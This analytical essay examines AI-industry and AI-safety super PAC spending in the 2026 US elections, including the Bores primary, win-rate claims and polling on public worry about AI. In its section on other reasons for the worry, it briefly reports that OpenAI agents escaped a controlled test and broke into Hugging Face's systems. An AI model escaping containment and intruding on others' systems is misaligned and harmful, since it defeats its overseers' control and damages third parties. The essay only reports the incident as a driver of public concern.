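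In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified Schachtel, the Dossier's publisher, as a senior policy adviser at the advocacy arm of the Innovation Council, a group that has not disclosed its donors. Popular Information reported in *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* that Sacks had endorsed the council. The council had drafted web pages that called worries about AI safety and lost jobs "hoaxes", then taken them offline. Model Republic also found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share a series of articles, and that most of their posts did not disclose the payment. Schachtel wrote some of the articles, and some attacked "AI doomers".

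Model Republic belongs to Johnston's Midas Project, so it isn't neutral either. It published its data and explained how it traced the tracking links, so anyone can check that work, but it inferred the payments from those links and the marketing firm's old contract terms. Likewise, Schachtel's job doesn't make his claims about Tarbell or Humans First wrong, and anyone can check them against the grants and incorporation papers.

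## AI money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 both AI camps had their own super PACs, and each attacked the other's donors. The two camps spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on a single Democratic contest in Manhattan, and the winner disowned both on election night. Democrats swept the midterms in November while attacking "AI billionaires". Fear of AI kept growing despite the charge that billionaires were funding it. Attacks on the industry's donors probably did more damage, partly because two of those donors pulled back.

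### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was a lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans each year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) cites a June 2025 poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. In November 2025, before the governor had signed the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress.

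Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and frighten other politicians. Bores is the only candidate Leading the Future has opposed, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was also an underdog. His main rival, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director, and both Nadler and Hochul endorsed Lasher.

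The table uses Transformer's spending figures.

| Spender | Main donors | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the AI company Perplexity | Over $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | The Public First network | Over $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | $3.3 million | For Bores |
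| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg | Himself | At least $10 million | For Lasher |

Bores's outside supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. But with Bloomberg's money included, the two candidates had roughly equal outside help.

Lasher beat Bores on 23 June by about 39% to 35%, with most votes counted. In November 2025, traders on Kalshi, a betting market, gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. By the day before the vote, Bores had risen to 31% and Lasher to 68%. An independent poll in April put Bores nine points behind. In May, all the polls had the gap at four points or less, and some had Bores ahead.

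Bores gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him. Some of his supporters think the attack helped by making him famous, and it did bring him national coverage and more money. But most of the safety groups' spending came late, and he might have gained anyway as voters got to know him. The race was also close enough that the attack, Nadler's endorsement or Bloomberg's $10 million could each have decided it, since Bores would have tied Lasher if 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to him.

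### How each side used the other's donors

Leading the Future ran advertisements criticising Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike for its immigration work, and for taking donations from Palantir employees. But a Palantir co-founder also donated to Leading the Future, according to Janssen.

The advertisements also attacked him for getting support from rival super PACs. When Janssen asked Leading the Future about its spending, it blamed "Anthropic and its allies" for putting $21 million into the race through "5 dark-money super PACs". The term "dark-money" fits only some of that spending. Larsen's donations were public, and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) identifies him as an Anthropic investor. But the largest of the committees, Jobs and Democracy, got much of its money from Public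 First Action, which does not disclose most of its donors.

The undisclosed sum has also grown. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Public First Action had given its three super PACs a total of $24.3 million. By then, Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's ban on using that money for elections, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it has not named.

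Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

Bores made his opponents' wealth a campaign theme. His strategist Alyssa Cass told Janssen that the opponents wanted to show politicians that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". In his concession speech, Bores said the same "handful of oligarchs" were "fueling Donald Trump", which linked the AI dispute to a politician Manhattan Democrats already hated. The link had some basis. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

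Lasher directed the charge at both camps. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on jobs, children or the environment, according to Fortune (2026). This was imprecise, since OpenAI denies funding Leading the Future and Anthropic attached a condition to its gifts. But voters could hardly be expected to follow those distinctions, and Lasher had no reason to explain them.

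He did not run as the industry's candidate either. He had promised a wage insurance programme and a national moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Leading the Future therefore removed the author of one AI law but got a congressman who wants different restrictions.

### Donors who pulled back

The race had a clearer effect on Leading the Future's own funders. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

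ALEC suffered similar losses in 2012, when a few companies decided that membership wasn't worth the embarrassment. Neither retreat required a change in public opinion. Brockman had to get along with his colleagues. Conway was a Democrat funding a group whose other big donors mostly gave to Republicans, so he may have left for that reason as much as for anything Bores said.

Donors on the safety side have not pulled back in the same way. In July, a month after the primary, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC. The accusation that Anthropic was funding fear of AI was unlikely to embarrass the company, because it publicizes its own worries about the technology.

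### What the win counts leave out

Both networks claimed success in November.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Won | 10 | 41 |
| Share that won | 59% | 85% |

The counts come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Not all of the spending went to congressional races. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

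Leading the Future's 85% win rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because so many of its candidates were almost certain to win. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, on average 42 of the 48 will win even if its money changes nothing. Those odds are invented, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, $21.3 million of it into the Bores race.

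Leading the Future told TechCrunch that money goes further in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and influence their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This is a reasonable argument, since a primary in a safe district effectively chooses the member of Congress. By July, 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost, according to CNBC. But many of the winners were probably favourites, so these results don't show how much the spending helped.

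Winners also don't have to agree with the donors who paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Koltai found that one of the network's advertisements said McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Public First's committees ran similar advertisements for both parties.

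In competitive races, by contrast, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 decided by the morning after the election (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto, including more than $64 million spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate.

Public First's lower win rate partly reflects its choice of harder races, though its best results also came where political conditions favored its candidates. The Democrats it backed did well, and several of the Republicans lost. Its money most plausibly mattered in a North Carolina primary in March, where it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger.

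### South Carolina and the "AI billionaires"

The industry spent heavily on one competitive Senate race, in South Carolina, where American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, and a new group closely linked to the network tried to save the Republican senator, Darline Graham, in the last weeks of the campaign. Miller and colleagues put the total at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

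Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Brad Carson, who leads Public First, concluded from her loss that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups spent little or nothing. Graham was also Trump's choice for the seat in a year when voters were angry with him. The late money may even have come because she was already losing, as Bloomberg's advertising did in Cook County.

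Other Democrats attacked donors in general. James Talarico, who won the Texas seat after Elon Musk spent $205 million against him, told supporters they had sent a message to "every billionaire mega-donor", according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said after the vote that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff mocked "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning about extinction, a criticism that applies to both AI camps.

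Casar and his colleagues had a much better-known target than Harry Reid did when he attacked the Koch brothers. Nearly everyone has heard of Musk, and voters don't need a data centre in the next town explained to them. But like Reid, they attacked big donors while their own party benefited from them. Bloomberg gave $116 million to support Democrats in the midterms, and the Democrats' main Senate super PAC spent $333 million with help from donors it did not have to name.

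A separate group, the Guardrails Alliance, started a super PAC in June to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. It spent against two Republicans, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles. All three lost. A swing against Republicans could explain the first two losses but not that of Gomez, who ran in a strongly Democratic city. His defeat is the best hint that attacking a candidate's donors can hurt an incumbent when party doesn't decide the race, but one race with a well-funded challenger can't establish this.

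### How worried Americans were

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was also 52% in Pew's August 2023 survey, more than two years before David Sacks blamed donors for the public's distrust.

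Questions that pollsters repeated more recently show a modest rise in concern about AI. Quinnipiac (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes toward AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest share since the poll began asking the question in March, but a three-point rise could be chance.

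Comparing polls that use different wording and samples can be misleading. In a Fox News survey from November 2025, the month of Sacks's post, 37% of voters called AI good for society. In October 2026 an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll put the figure at 42%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Taken together, these figures would mean that opinion of AI improved during a year of break-ins and extinction warnings, which is hard to believe.

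The most quoted figure comes from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults taken on 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 26% who chose "moderate" and 17% who thought it almost certain. The pollster, the London firm Public First, is not the American super PAC network. At the polls in November, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

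Worry about AI did not at first make it an important issue for voters. In a survey of 3,008 voters taken around the start of June, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### What the charge against the safety donors did

Public worry rose, or at least did not fall, in the year after Sacks made the charge. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after the administration began attacking effective altruism in September. This rules out a large drop in worry from the attack, but not a small one. If events raised worry by eight points and the attack lowered it by three, polls would show a rise of five.

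The attack probably reached few people who weren't already following the argument. YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* found that 19% of people in a larger survey said they had heard of it, but only 2.6% still seemed to know it after checks for guessing. Both surveys came before the administration's campaign, which must have raised awareness. If an attack on the movement changed the minds of a fifth of those who knew it, national opinion would move by about half a point at 2.6% recognition and about four points at 22%.

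No published poll or experiment appears to have tested the message by telling some people, chosen at random, who funds AI safety groups and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Such a test would be cheap, and both sides may well have run one privately. The experiments on scientists' motives suggest that the message would do more damage to expert warnings about extinction than to a neighbour's objection to a data centre.

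The results also count against Sacks's theory that donors' money produced the distrust. The safety donors spent far more on elections in 2026 than before, but much of the money bought advertisements that didn't mention AI, and concern was high before they started.

The charge may have had more effect on officials. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and rejected an international slowdown even after the heads of the leading companies asked for one. He had opposed regulation long before that, so the attack on effective altruists may only have given his officials a way to explain a decision they had already made.

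### Other reasons for the worry

Data centres were the AI issue most visible to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, and that large majorities opposed having one nearby. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres is distinct from fear of extinction, because a person can hate the noise and the power bills without thinking that AI will kill anyone. CBS found some overlap, since people who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the most opposed to a data centre in their community.

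Voters also feared for jobs from the beginning. In the November 2025 Fox News poll, 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 10% expected the opposite. In the ABC poll a year later, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That broadly supports Matthew Adelstein's point that the public's worries differ from the donors', though a third of the country is still a lot of people to be worried about extinction.

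In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, a larger share than for any other danger ABC reported. Nobody had asked the same question before July, so the poll can't show how much of this concern came from the break-in.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slower pace came just before the Politico poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. A warning from someone who has given up a well-paid job is more persuasive than one from a salaried lobbyist. But in June, 27% of voters already expected extinction, so the resignation can't have created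 that fear, though it probably made people talk about it.

None of this explains much of the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad or who had suffered from inflation backed Democrats for the House, and that most voters thought military action against Iran was a mistake. Republicans also faced the midterm losses usual for a president's party. Opponents of data centres mostly voted Democratic too, but many would have done so whatever was being built nearby.

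### Signs of a party divide

The table compares party groups in the autumn polls. The Politico rows, from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), sort people by their 2024 vote, while the other rows, from the ABC poll, sort them by party.

| Opinion | Everyone | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Politico) | 63% | 72% | 61% |
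| Pause AI development (Politico) | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC) | 57% | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (ABC) | 54% | 66% | 36% |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 10 to 16 points on most of these questions, far less than the 60 points that now separate them on guns. The gap is widest on inequality, where the parties disagree even when AI is not involved.

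The partisan gap on extinction risk may have grown during the autumn, from nine points to 16. In the September poll, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters thought the risk significant or almost certain. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. The change is consistent with partisan views hardening after a month of attacks on "doomers", but the polls worded the question differently, and one grouped people by vote while the other grouped them by party. Republicans were also already more positive about AI than Democrats in the Fox poll of November 2025.

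Politicians are dividing over AI faster than voters are. Several leading Democrats in the new House majority want to investigate the AI companies, while the administration treats safety warnings as the work of a hostile movement. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called the Alliance for a Better Future warned in an advertisement that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". The advertisement gave Republican voters a reason to oppose regulation that was unrelated to what the rules would say. The Republican the group supported lost, in a state that Democrats rarely win.

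Other evidence suggests the opposite. Most Republicans oppose a data centre in their own area, according to CBS, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Steve Bannon and Sanders have both called for federal action. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that her party's "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where it was most needed.

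Republican officials who want to regulate AI therefore still have voters behind them, and supporters of a federal law need those officials. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted after the election that no AI bill can pass the Senate without 60 votes. His group needs only 41 senators to stay opposed, which is much easier if people come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.
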